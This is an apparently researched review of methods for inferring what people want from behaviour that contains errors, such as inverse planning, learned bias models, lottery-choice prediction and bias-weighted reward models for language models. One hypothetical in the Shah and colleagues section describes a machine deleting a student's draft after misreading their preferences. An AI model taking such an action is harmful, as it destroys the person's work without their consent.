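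| Task | Possible goals | SIPS accuracy | Noisy-rational accuracy | SIPS seconds per step | Noisy-rational seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Collecting gems behind doors | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

In the gem and server tasks, the noisy-rational method did no better than guessing, because its planning calculations never finished properly. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it a list in advance of the situations the agent would pass through, it was 80% to 100% accurate, and more accurate than SIPS in every task. A real observer couldn't have this information, but the comparison suggests that much of SIPS's advantage comes from saving computation.

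The error model matters more when a plan fails permanently. In one example, the agent walked past the door to the red gem and used its only key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem. The noisy-rational method still rated red as more likely, even with the advance information, whereas SIPS correctly inferred blue. A slower method from research on plan recognition was generally more accurate than SIPS across the four tasks, but it also got this example wrong because it assumes that every goal remains reachable.

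Two small pilot studies involved real people. In one, five or eight participants (the paper gives both figures) judged an agent's goal in ten mazes. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the noisy-rational method. In the other, five people solved the gem and block puzzles, and SIPS identified their goals in 79% and 73% of cases. SIPS therefore worked reasonably well on human plans, although its simulated planner only roughly approximated human planning.

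SIPS also needs a list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the observer instead comes up with possible goals from the actions seen so far, such as the word "pink" after an "i" is placed on an "n" in a word-building example. This approach keeps the limited planner but still treats errors in choosing actions as random.

### The cost of covering more errors

These models include only the errors that someone thought of and wrote down. A real person may also make several errors at once. If an observer considers eight kinds of error, each at five possible strengths, there are 390,625 combinations. With 25 possible reward functions, that makes nearly ten million different people to simulate.

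Each simulation can take a lot of computation. Rawat and Rust explain that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables that matter. If each variable can take ten values, three variables produce 1,000 situations and six produce a million. One round of the standard planning calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of situations, so going from three variables to six makes each round a million times longer.

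Banerjee and colleagues reduced this burden for one kind of error, failing to notice things. In their model, drivers pay attention to objects that seem worth the mental effort, but habit can also affect what they notice. A driver from southern California, for instance, may habitually ignore ice. To simulate a driver who has missed an object, they hide that object from a neural network that can already drive. This lets them model many kinds of inattention without training a new network for each.

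They tested the method on simulated drivers, first in a small grid world and then in traffic scenes that the self-driving car company Waymo had recorded on real roads. In the grid world, they simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits. The method estimated the tendency to overlook traffic cones better than the tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even drivers who tend to ignore parked cars will usually pay attention, so the habit rarely shows in their driving. Some of the habits that could do the most harm may therefore be the hardest to detect.

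The observer in these tests also knew what the driver wanted and had to infer only the bias. Inferring both at once brings back the problem from the previous section, that many combinations of wants and errors explain the same behaviour.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do estimate both, by assuming that several people demonstrating a task have the same underlying reward function. Each person acts on a distorted version of it:

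reward the person acts on = shared reward + that person's bias

Each person also has their own β. The algorithm estimates all of these together and gives people with a higher β more influence over the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it on simulated and human demonstrations. The method doesn't need a list of named biases, but it can't recognise a bias that everyone has. If everyone acts as though they valued health half as much as they do, the algorithm can't distinguish them from people who really value it that little.

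When no one has written a model of an error, an observer can instead give less weight to behavior the error may have affected, but this can discard useful evidence. Horter and colleagues point out that some methods distrust every response in a situation that tends to cause bias, including the responses that avoid it. An observer who ignored everything the smoker did after dinner would also ignore the evenings when they resisted, which are some of the best evidence that they want to quit. Other systems don't model systematic errors at all. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from descriptions in words, uses the noisy-rational model and acknowledges this limitation.

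### People who are still learning

Even a correct error model can go out of date, because people change as they gain experience. Hong and colleagues simulated partly trained *Lunar Lander* players, but each player's skill stayed fixed. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), Giles and Chan simulated people who improved while the observer watched.

In the simplest example, one action produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer learns nothing from their choices. The observer also learns nothing from the first choice of someone who is still learning what the actions do. But if that choice produces an apple, the person will tend to repeat it if they like apples and try the other action if they prefer bananas. The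 observer can learn from this change in behaviour, however unreliable the actions are.

Observers who overlook the fact that a person is learning do badly at inferring the reward. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, observers started by giving each one a 4% probability. After watching a learner make 181 attempts, an observer who assumed that the learner's policy never changed gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Observers who knew the person was learning, but were wrong about the details of the learning rule, usually did much better. For one type of learner, the probability was at least 20% across a wide range of wrong assumptions. The early attempts caused the most difficulty, which Giles and Chan see as a good reason to let people practise before recording them.

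*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives guarantees for an observer who doesn't know the learning rule. For example, the observer might be a service that recommends films to someone who is still discovering what they like. Its simplest strategy is to guess that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If no single choice can fall short of their favourite by more than 1 unit, and their choices fall short by 20 units in total while they learn, the service's guesses fall short by at most 21 units in total.

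If the person chooses noisily and their estimates of what they will enjoy become accurate, the observer can also work out how much they like each kind of film. Someone who has picked thrillers three times as often as comedies appears to value thrillers about 1.1/β more. Early, uninformed choices distort this estimate less as the observer sees more choices.

Both guarantees depend on the person's mistakes fading with experience. This assumption is reasonable for someone who doesn't yet know they enjoy thrillers, but it doesn't fit a long-standing habit such as smoking, because the smoker may already know what they would prefer and still not do it.

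### Simulated people and real ones

Most of the people in these tests were simulated, including all of those studied by Giles and Chan, Banerjee and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues used simulation partly because researchers have no independent record of what a real person wants, a problem the studies of temptation also faced.

Hong and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided this problem with real people by giving them a goal. The *Lunar Lander* players had to reach a particular pad, and the puzzle solvers had to collect a particular gem or spell a particular word. The researchers could then check the answers. This method works well for clumsiness and poor planning, but it is less suited to temptation, because what the smoker wants is in dispute, whereas a player who crashes the spacecraft didn't want to crash it.

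## Reward learning with error models learned from data

An engineer who writes an error model by hand has to think of the error first. The alternative is to have a machine learn the whole planner, errors included, from examples of what people do. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) ran the first direct test of this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. An observer whose only error model is hyperbolic discounting might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

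### Learning a planner and running it backwards

Suppose the planner's only unknown number is the present-bias factor, and β is 1. In one task, the observer knows that the person is choosing between rewards worth 4 units now and 6 units later. The person takes the 4 units 73% of the time, which implies that their value exceeds the discounted value of the 6 units by ln(73/27), or about 1. So 4 − 6 × factor = 1, and the factor is 0.5.

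The observer can then use this planner to infer wants that are unknown. If the person is equally likely to choose a treat worth 4 now and better health later, and the planner halves the value of later rewards, then health is worth 8 to them. An observer who assumed no bias would have estimated 4.

Shah and colleagues did this with a planner that has far more adjustable numbers. They used a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose structure imitates the standard formula for planning ahead. It takes in a map and a reward for each square, updates each square's value ten times using the values of its neighbours, and puts out a probability for each move. Because the update rule is adjustable, the network can learn to plan as badly as the person does. Training repeatedly nudges some of the numbers in whichever direction brings the network's moves closer to the person's:

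1. To learn the planner, hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network.
2. To infer the rewards, hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Learning an error model from data needs further assumptions, because any behaviour fits any wants given a suitable planner. In the example, an observer without data from the first task would know only that the factor times the value of health is 4. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Even then, someone who always pursues their wants perfectly looks the same as someone with the opposite wants who always acts against them, so each version of the method adds another assumption.

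One version assumes the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks, as in the example. The other assumes people are close to optimal. It first trains a network, the planner, to imitate a simulated optimal agent and makes an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts both together until they fit the person's behaviour.

In the example, an observer using the second version would start with a factor of 1 and a value of 4 for health. If the treat and the health benefit were both a week away, the observer would predict an even split between them. If the person instead chooses health 88% of the time, a factor of 0.5 and a value of 8 fit both observations, so the observer can discover the bias without knowing any rewards. This works because the example allows only one kind of bias. A flexible network can fit the same choices in many other ways, so its starting point matters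 more, and "close to optimal" is a bad starting point for the smoker.

### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in random grid worlds, each with seven squares that the person wanted to reach or avoid. One person planned optimally, one was short-sighted, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. An overconfident person underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and an underconfident person overestimated it. Six more people planned in the same ways but chose with random noise.

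Each method had 8,000 examples of behaviour. The known-reward version learned the planner from 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a machine would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate simulated people who were optimal or noisily rational, then used it to infer rewards without adapting it to the person. They also replaced the network with an exact planning calculation that treats the person as close to optimal. The table shows their results averaged over simulated people with and without noise.

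| Observer's planner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal choices | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

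On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the planner improved it. For the optimal person, the exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the learned planners. The exact calculation also beat the learned planners for all five biased people without noise, although it ignored their biases.

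The exact calculation did very badly for people whose choices were noisy, because it didn't account for noise. The published comparison doesn't include an exact calculation that does, which would be a fairer test of the network. The loss from using a network is therefore clear only for people who choose consistently.

The method did best on noisy hyperbolic discounters, the simulated people most like the smoker. After learning from known rewards, the network scored over 98% for both the naive and the sophisticated kind. The network that assumed noisy rationality and the one that learned from a near-optimal start each averaged about 76%.

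The scoring was also lenient, because a machine can collect most of the reward by finding the best square and staying there. To do that, it only has to notice where the person ends up. This helps explain why assuming optimal choices worked so well for biased people who eventually reached the right place. That assumption would fail for someone whose error keeps them away from what they want most.

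Researchers have done little to build on the method directly. *Human irrationality* described its benefit as very limited. Most of the methods listed in Horter and colleagues' 2026 review of the field adjusted β, for example according to the person's expertise or the type of feedback. Their example of learning people's decision procedures was still the 2019 paper.

### Inferring how far ahead someone thought

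Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. One such approach is to write the planner by hand and learn only how much thinking the person does. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) imagine someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out without getting longer, this person goes to the blue star instead. The noisy-rational model can't explain the switch, because each route has the same value as before. An observer who recognises that the person's planning is limited could help by pointing out the first turn towards the orange star.

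In their model, each person has a *budget*, the number of planning steps they take before acting:

P(action | wants) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | wants, budget)

The sum runs over all possible budgets. This takes little computation if the planner improves its answer one step at a time, because a 20-step calculation also produces the answer for every smaller budget.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents in mazes, with planning budgets from 1 to 20. Their model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-rational model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so they attribute its remaining mistakes to wrong estimates of what the agents wanted, even though the model assumed the right kind of planner.

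The model showed little or no gain on human data. It was tested on a game where one player describes a colour and the other has to pick it out. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a noisy-rational version. With games grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of moves when players were grouped by rating, compared with 43.8% for an earlier search-based model. The inferred budgets rose with the players' ratings and with the time available for each move, which suggests that the budgets measure something real. But everyone already knew that the players wanted to win, so the chess result can't show that budgets help an observer infer what people want.

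### When a simulator supplies the answers

Other systems learn to infer beliefs and wants from examples that include the right answers. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places, some of which they wrongly believed to be closed. The system estimates a pedestrian's lasting preferences from ten earlier trips and uses five recent trips to help infer beliefs. If someone used to visit a cafe regularly but has stopped, they may think it has closed.

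The system then predicts the pedestrian's destination using only these estimates and the path so far. Researchers can therefore change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. When they changed the estimate so that the pedestrian believed a place was closed, the system became less likely to predict a visit there, though the effects were complicated. The system predicted destinations about as well as a similar network that was not limited to these inputs.

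This is a form of correction, because the system can infer that someone still likes a cafe they no longer visit. But it corrects only for false beliefs, and it assumes that people take nearly the shortest route to their destination. Its training also depends on the simulator's record of what each pedestrian believed and wanted. Doering and colleagues point out that no such record exists for real people, and that without one, researchers can't tell whether a system has inferred a mental state or only something correlated with it.

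*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also depends on labels. It trains a network to infer what a partner in the cooking game *Overcooked* is about to do, such as pick up an onion, and the game provides the labels for training.

### Predicting choices between lotteries

The best results on real people come from combining psychological theory with machine learning. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, built on a theory called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. As *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains, BEAST simulates 4,000 people, each of whom chooses lottery A over lottery B if

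(difference in estimated average payoff) + (difference in a few imagined outcomes) + noise > 0

Suppose option A pays 10 for certain, and option B pays 11 with a probability of 90% and otherwise nothing. A is worth slightly more on average, 10 against 9.9. But someone who judges B by imagining five outcomes will imagine five wins 59% of the time, and B will then look better by 1. Leaving aside any noise in the choice itself, this person picks B more often than not. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational would conclude that they value B more, perhaps because they enjoy taking risks.

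Plonsky and colleagues gave BEAST's prediction, along with a description of the lotteries and some measures based on the same theory, to an algorithm that combines many small decision trees. They scored this hybrid by the share of predictable variation that it captured:

(error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − unavoidable error)

The unavoidable error comes from testing a limited number of people. The table compares the hybrid with the original theory, which was not refit to the new data.

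| Data | BEAST alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction competition with 60 new tasks | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Nearly 10,000 choice tasks | 65.8% | 96.2% |
| 15 experiments by other researchers | 36% | 94.8% |

With the theory, the algorithm needed far less data. On the largest dataset, Plonsky and colleagues found that the hybrid predicted slightly better after training on 176 tasks than a leading neural network did after training on about 9,000. This supports the middle ground that Shah and colleagues recommended, at least for predicting choices. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* goes further by rewriting BEAST so that a computer can adjust its parameters in small steps, as it does when training a neural network. In principle, an observer could invert such a model to infer unknown payoffs from people's choices.

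The hybrid is given the payoffs and predicts what share of people will choose each lottery. This is easier than working out the payoffs from the choices, as an observer of the smoker has to do.

### Good predictions from the wrong wants

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the method that best predicted an optimal person's moves learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. This method trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, without the near-optimal starting point. It predicted 72% of the moves in new mazes, but its inferred rewards were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of the moves, when random guessing among the five possible moves would get 20%. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult.

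A network can also predict choices well while making little use of rewards. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, simulated people choosing repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. In one condition, they picked the option that had paid best in their experience, apart from occasional random choices. A language model trained on their behaviour typically gave their actual next choice a probability of 68%, close to the 70% given by the formula that generated the choices.

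Xie then replaced each person's past payoffs with someone else's but kept the past choices. The probability from the true formula fell to 9%, but the language model's fell only to 56%. The model could apparently rely on past choices, since someone who keeps picking an option has probably been doing well from it. Running such a model backwards to infer rewards would be unreliable, because even a large change in the rewards barely changes its predictions.

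The difference matters most when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and hardly varied, so past behaviour gave little direct evidence of what people would do under a lower tax. Economists inferred what car owners value, then simulated the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off.

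That conclusion assumes people buy the cars that suit them best. If buyers give too little attention to future fuel costs, the model might still predict their purchases correctly, but the claim that they would be better off could be wrong.

### What a machine could learn from

People often see each other in situations where the goal is obvious, such as catching a train, and learn who tends to run late. Machines can learn from large amounts of this kind of evidence. One source, besides the lottery experiments, is *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games with set payoffs. The learning methods need a lot of this evidence, though. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which compares a newer method with Shah and colleagues' original code, follows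 them in using 7,000 tasks with known rewards for every 1,000 in which the reward has to be inferred.

Calling these rewards "known" is a normative assumption, because someone who picks the riskier lottery may have made a mistake or may enjoy the risk.

The lessons also may not carry over far. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Even among lottery experiments, the hybrid's score fell from 94.8% to an average of 85.3% when it predicted an experiment it had not trained on. Lottery experiments are much more like each other than like cases involving cravings, so the score may fall further there.

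There is also no obvious way to create a known-reward task for smoking. Researchers could measure how much they would have to pay a smoker to abstain, but that amount would reflect both the craving and any real wish to smoke.

Spoken explanations can fill some of these gaps. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot notices which aspects of a task a person's demonstrations have left unclear and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might focus on not spilling it and forget to keep it away from a laptop. When learning from the new demonstrations, the robot gives each aspect its own β, high for those it asked about and low for the rest. This down-weights the demonstrations selectively, relying on the conversation to show what the person was paying attention to.

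A smoker could likewise tell a machine that a particular cigarette was a lapse, which the machine couldn't learn from behaviour alone. The machine would still need to estimate how reliable the statement was, since students in the study of biased polls overstated how much they would give to charity.

Human observers can also draw on their own experience. They know roughly what they wanted when they ate a whole packet of biscuits or put off a phone call, and they have thousands of such tasks to learn from. If they assume that other people plan much as they do, they can apply what they have learned to a friend. But this knowledge has gaps. Fedyk's participants expected almost no present bias in themselves, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's tired observers misjudged people who were fresh.

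A machine has no cravings of its own, but its designers could collect what people know about theirs, for instance by asking thousands of people which recent choices they regretted and why. The answers would include examples of temptation that no lottery experiment contains, along with any mistakes people make about themselves.

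## Language models as a source of human judgement about error

People have written down much of what they know about mistakes. Novels, advice columns and online forums are full of explanations of why someone stayed in the wrong job or went back to smoking. Language models learn by predicting such text, so they may pick up human habits of interpretation. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models asked to explain someone's choice reliably give reasonable explanations that suit the subject. Such explanations also helped algorithms learn people's preferences about films and moral dilemmas.

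A language model might therefore supply the shared human judgement that Armstrong proposes as a normative assumption. But text is an uneven record of how people behave. *CogBias* (2026) points out that human biases pervade the text that models learn from, but *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) argues that editing removes many mistakes from books and articles, which could lead models to underestimate how often people make them.

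An observer could use a language model to predict whether the smoker will smoke after dinner, to infer from past behaviour whether the smoker wants to quit, or to identify which cigarettes were probably lapses. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

### Predicting gambles

To test prediction, Liu and colleagues asked five language models which of two gambles a person would choose, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the models' answers with people's real choices in 9,831 problems, each faced by at least 15 people, and with a simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher *expected value* (its average payoff over many tries).

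| Who or what chose or predicted | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus, step by step | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

Reasoning step by step brought GPT-4 Turbo's predictions much closer to the expected-value rule, but hardly any closer to what people did.

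The contrast between 0.94 and 0.48 overstates the problem somewhat. The prompts described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages an expected-value calculation. When reasoning step by step, the models also chose a single gamble for each problem, as the rule does. The human data are shares, such as 60% choosing the first gamble, so the models' answers could match the rule's perfectly but could not perfectly match the human data.

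These points don't explain everything. When Liu and colleagues asked for the share of people who would choose each gamble, the predictions moved away from the expected-value rule without getting closer to people's choices. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen.

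### Reading wants from choices

To test inference, Liu and colleagues used the 47 choices between bags of sweets from Jern and colleagues' experiment. They showed the models all 1,081 possible pairs of choices and asked which choice in each pair more strongly suggested that the person liked sweet X. They then ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for electric shocks. When it answered immediately, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. The result for shocks is more interesting because people's rankings there differ more from those of the rational models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for shocks was closer to people's than to either rational model's, with which it correlated at 0.74 at most. This suggests that GPT-4o had learned something about how people interpret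 choices, as well as how to solve the puzzle.

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share a human tendency to assume that others act rationally. But the cards gave no reason to suspect a mistake, so a model could score 0.97 however well or badly it recognises mistakes.

A model that interprets choices as people do can still draw the wrong conclusions if it misjudges how people choose. Suppose half of gamblers care only about money, and the other half enjoy risk so much that they always take the riskier option. Someone chooses the riskier of two gambles, even though it has the lower expected value. If the observer expects money-minded people to make this mistake 5% of the time, the odds are 20 to 1 that this person enjoys risk. If money-minded people really make it 40% of the time, the odds should be only 2.5 to 1. An observer who overestimates people's rationality will mistake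 ordinary errors for unusual wants.

People may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict other people's gambles, but they cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were. GPT-4o may have learned this expectation from people, but these data don't show whether it overestimates rationality more than people do.

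Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match what people expect of each other and one to match what people do. An observer inferring what someone wants would need both kinds of knowledge. It would need an accurate account of how people behave to calculate the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and human judgement to decide which parts of that behaviour are errors.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and most later studies have asked somewhat different questions. In the most relevant one, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well language models predicted each response. For each family of models, they compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow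 instructions, reason or process images.

The further training nearly always made predictions of human responses worse. The decline was small but grew with each generation of the Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while base models kept getting better at predicting people's responses. Reasoning tasks showed some of the largest declines, perhaps because developers reward correct answers and people often give incorrect ones. Describing the participant to the model, for instance by age, education and answers to questionnaires, made almost no difference to predictions about individuals.

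Other studies have looked at the gambles that models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and 3% of the time when it was lower. For the older GPT-4o mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that most older models could calculate expected value but gave more weight to the details of the scenario, while newer models act on the calculation.

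A capable model could in principle make choices that differ from its predictions about people. GPT-4o didn't do this. When asked to play the games itself, it followed the expected-value rule about as closely as it predicted others would. This is some indirect evidence that newer models will overestimate people's rationality too.

Training language models on human behaviour can improve their predictions of it. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on some of the experiments in their collection, was 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting responses in tasks it hadn't seen. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar model, Chiron, which predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28.4% more accurately than leading general-purpose models. For forecasting what people will do, a model of this kind is probably a better choice than an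 ordinary assistant.

### Flagging suspect labels

A language model can identify a mistake without predicting how often people make it. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with the Linda problem, a well-known psychology puzzle. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A language model that applies this rule can mark the answer as suspect.

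Horter and colleagues use such judgements when they train a reward model on labels, each of which records that someone preferred one answer to another. For each label, a language model estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the preference. The rationality parameter for that label is then

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls around it.

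The reward model uses β in the noisy-rational formula:

P(person prefers the better answer) = logistic(β × difference in reward)

If one answer is worth 1 unit more than the other, a β of 1 predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, while a β of 0.1 predicts about 52%, which is close to chance. A label with a low β is therefore weak evidence of which answer is better, and training on it hardly changes the reward model.

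On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues set k to 30 and θ to 0.4, which makes the formula work almost like a switch.

| Estimated chance of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

A label with a D of 0.3 counts almost fully, while one with a D of 0.5 hardly counts at all.

As with the smoker's cigarettes, lowering β equally for every label wouldn't change which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose three people prefer the biased answer to a question and one prefers the correct answer. If the reward model starts by scoring both answers equally, each label pushes the scores towards the chosen answer with a strength proportional to β. With β at 1 for everyone, the net push is 2 towards the biased answer. If β is 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the correct one, the net push is 0.8 towards the correct answer.

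### Training on mostly biased labels

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one biased, and created labels that usually favoured the biased answer, by three to one in the main test.

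ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking judged the smaller set and identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs. A much smaller model, Mistral 7B Instruct, judged the larger set and was right in 82% of pairs. For some biases, Mistral tended to pick the less biased answer, so Horter and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers for each bias to identify where this happened and reverse its judgements.

They then trained a reward model on the weighted labels and used it to train a language model, also a version of Mistral 7B. The table shows how often the language model correctly answered new questions from the larger set. Before this training, it answered 42.4% correctly.

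| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

In the three-to-one test, other fixed values of β, from 0.1 to 0.9, did about as badly as 1, and so did values picked at random for each label. Adjusting β also improved a second model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training on the larger set didn't significantly change Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness.

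On the smaller set, the adjusted version scored 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for the fixed versions. It scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Horter and colleagues used the smaller set to test whether it is enough to know that a question tends to provoke bias. Setting β from the question alone gave an accuracy of 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. Setting it from the answer the person preferred gave 54.6%, and this improvement depended on the labels from people who resisted the bias.

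### How much the judge has to know

The results depend heavily on how accurately the language model judges. On the larger set, the model was more than 85% accurate for 21 of the biases, and for each of these, adjusting β raised the final score by more than 80 percentage points. For the four biases where the model was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

Horter and colleagues note that an ineffective judge did no more damage than fixed-β training, but fixed-β training left the language model giving correct answers only 1.8% of the time overall. For biases that the judge couldn't recognise, it would probably have been better not to train on the labels at all.

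Each pair also contained one correct answer and one biased one, so a judge that could tell which was more biased could usually tell which was correct. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with the simpler method of training on the judge's own answers. It is therefore unclear how much the human labels contributed.

The method also down-weights the labels it identifies as biased instead of correcting for the bias, so it relies mostly on the other labels. If nearly everyone gave the biased answer, the method would have almost nothing left to learn from, while an observer who knew the strength of the bias could still learn from how often people gave that answer.

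Horter and colleagues created the labels for these tests themselves, so at least some labels were always correct. Each simulated person either fell for a textbook bias or gave the right answer. But a real person comparing two long answers may prefer one partly because it sounds confident and partly because it is clearer. D estimates the chance that bias influenced the choice, but not how much of the preference would remain without the bias.

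The questions also had known right answers, unlike many questions of value. Someone who finishes a novel they aren't enjoying may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, or may just like finishing things. A judge that calls this choice a mistake is making a normative assumption, because no rule determines what the person should want in the way that the rules of probability determine the answer to the Linda problem.

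Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides what people say they prefer. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for errors of logic, but it is weaker for the smoker, because experiments can't show which of the smoker's choices reflects what they want.

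### Combining a language model with an inverse planner

Two systems from 2025 use a language model to set up the problem and Bayes' rule to do the inference. One is LIRAS, from *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025). Its language model takes a description and pictures of a scene and writes a small program that specifies what actions are possible, what the person can see, and what they might want or believe. An inverse planner based on SIPS then infers which desires and beliefs best explain the person's movements.

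This reduces the work of writing an observer by hand. For instance, when the instructions for a puzzle changed so that one key could open several doors, people realised that a player fetching the key might now be after either of two gems. LIRAS made the same adjustment, because the language model had written the new rule into the program. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, rated only one of the two gems as likely.

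The table shows correlations with human judgements in two older experiments, the food-truck study and one about an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain. In the last column, the language model wrote the same sort of program but then answered the questions itself.

| What observers inferred | LIRAS | o3 | LIRAS without the inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student believed | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
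| Which food the student wanted | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| How much the astronaut valued each package | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| How tiring each terrain was | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the programs, was small and cheap, and nearly all of the system's success depended on the explicit inference. Newer models may depend less on it, since o3 already matched or beat LIRAS on several of the gem puzzles.

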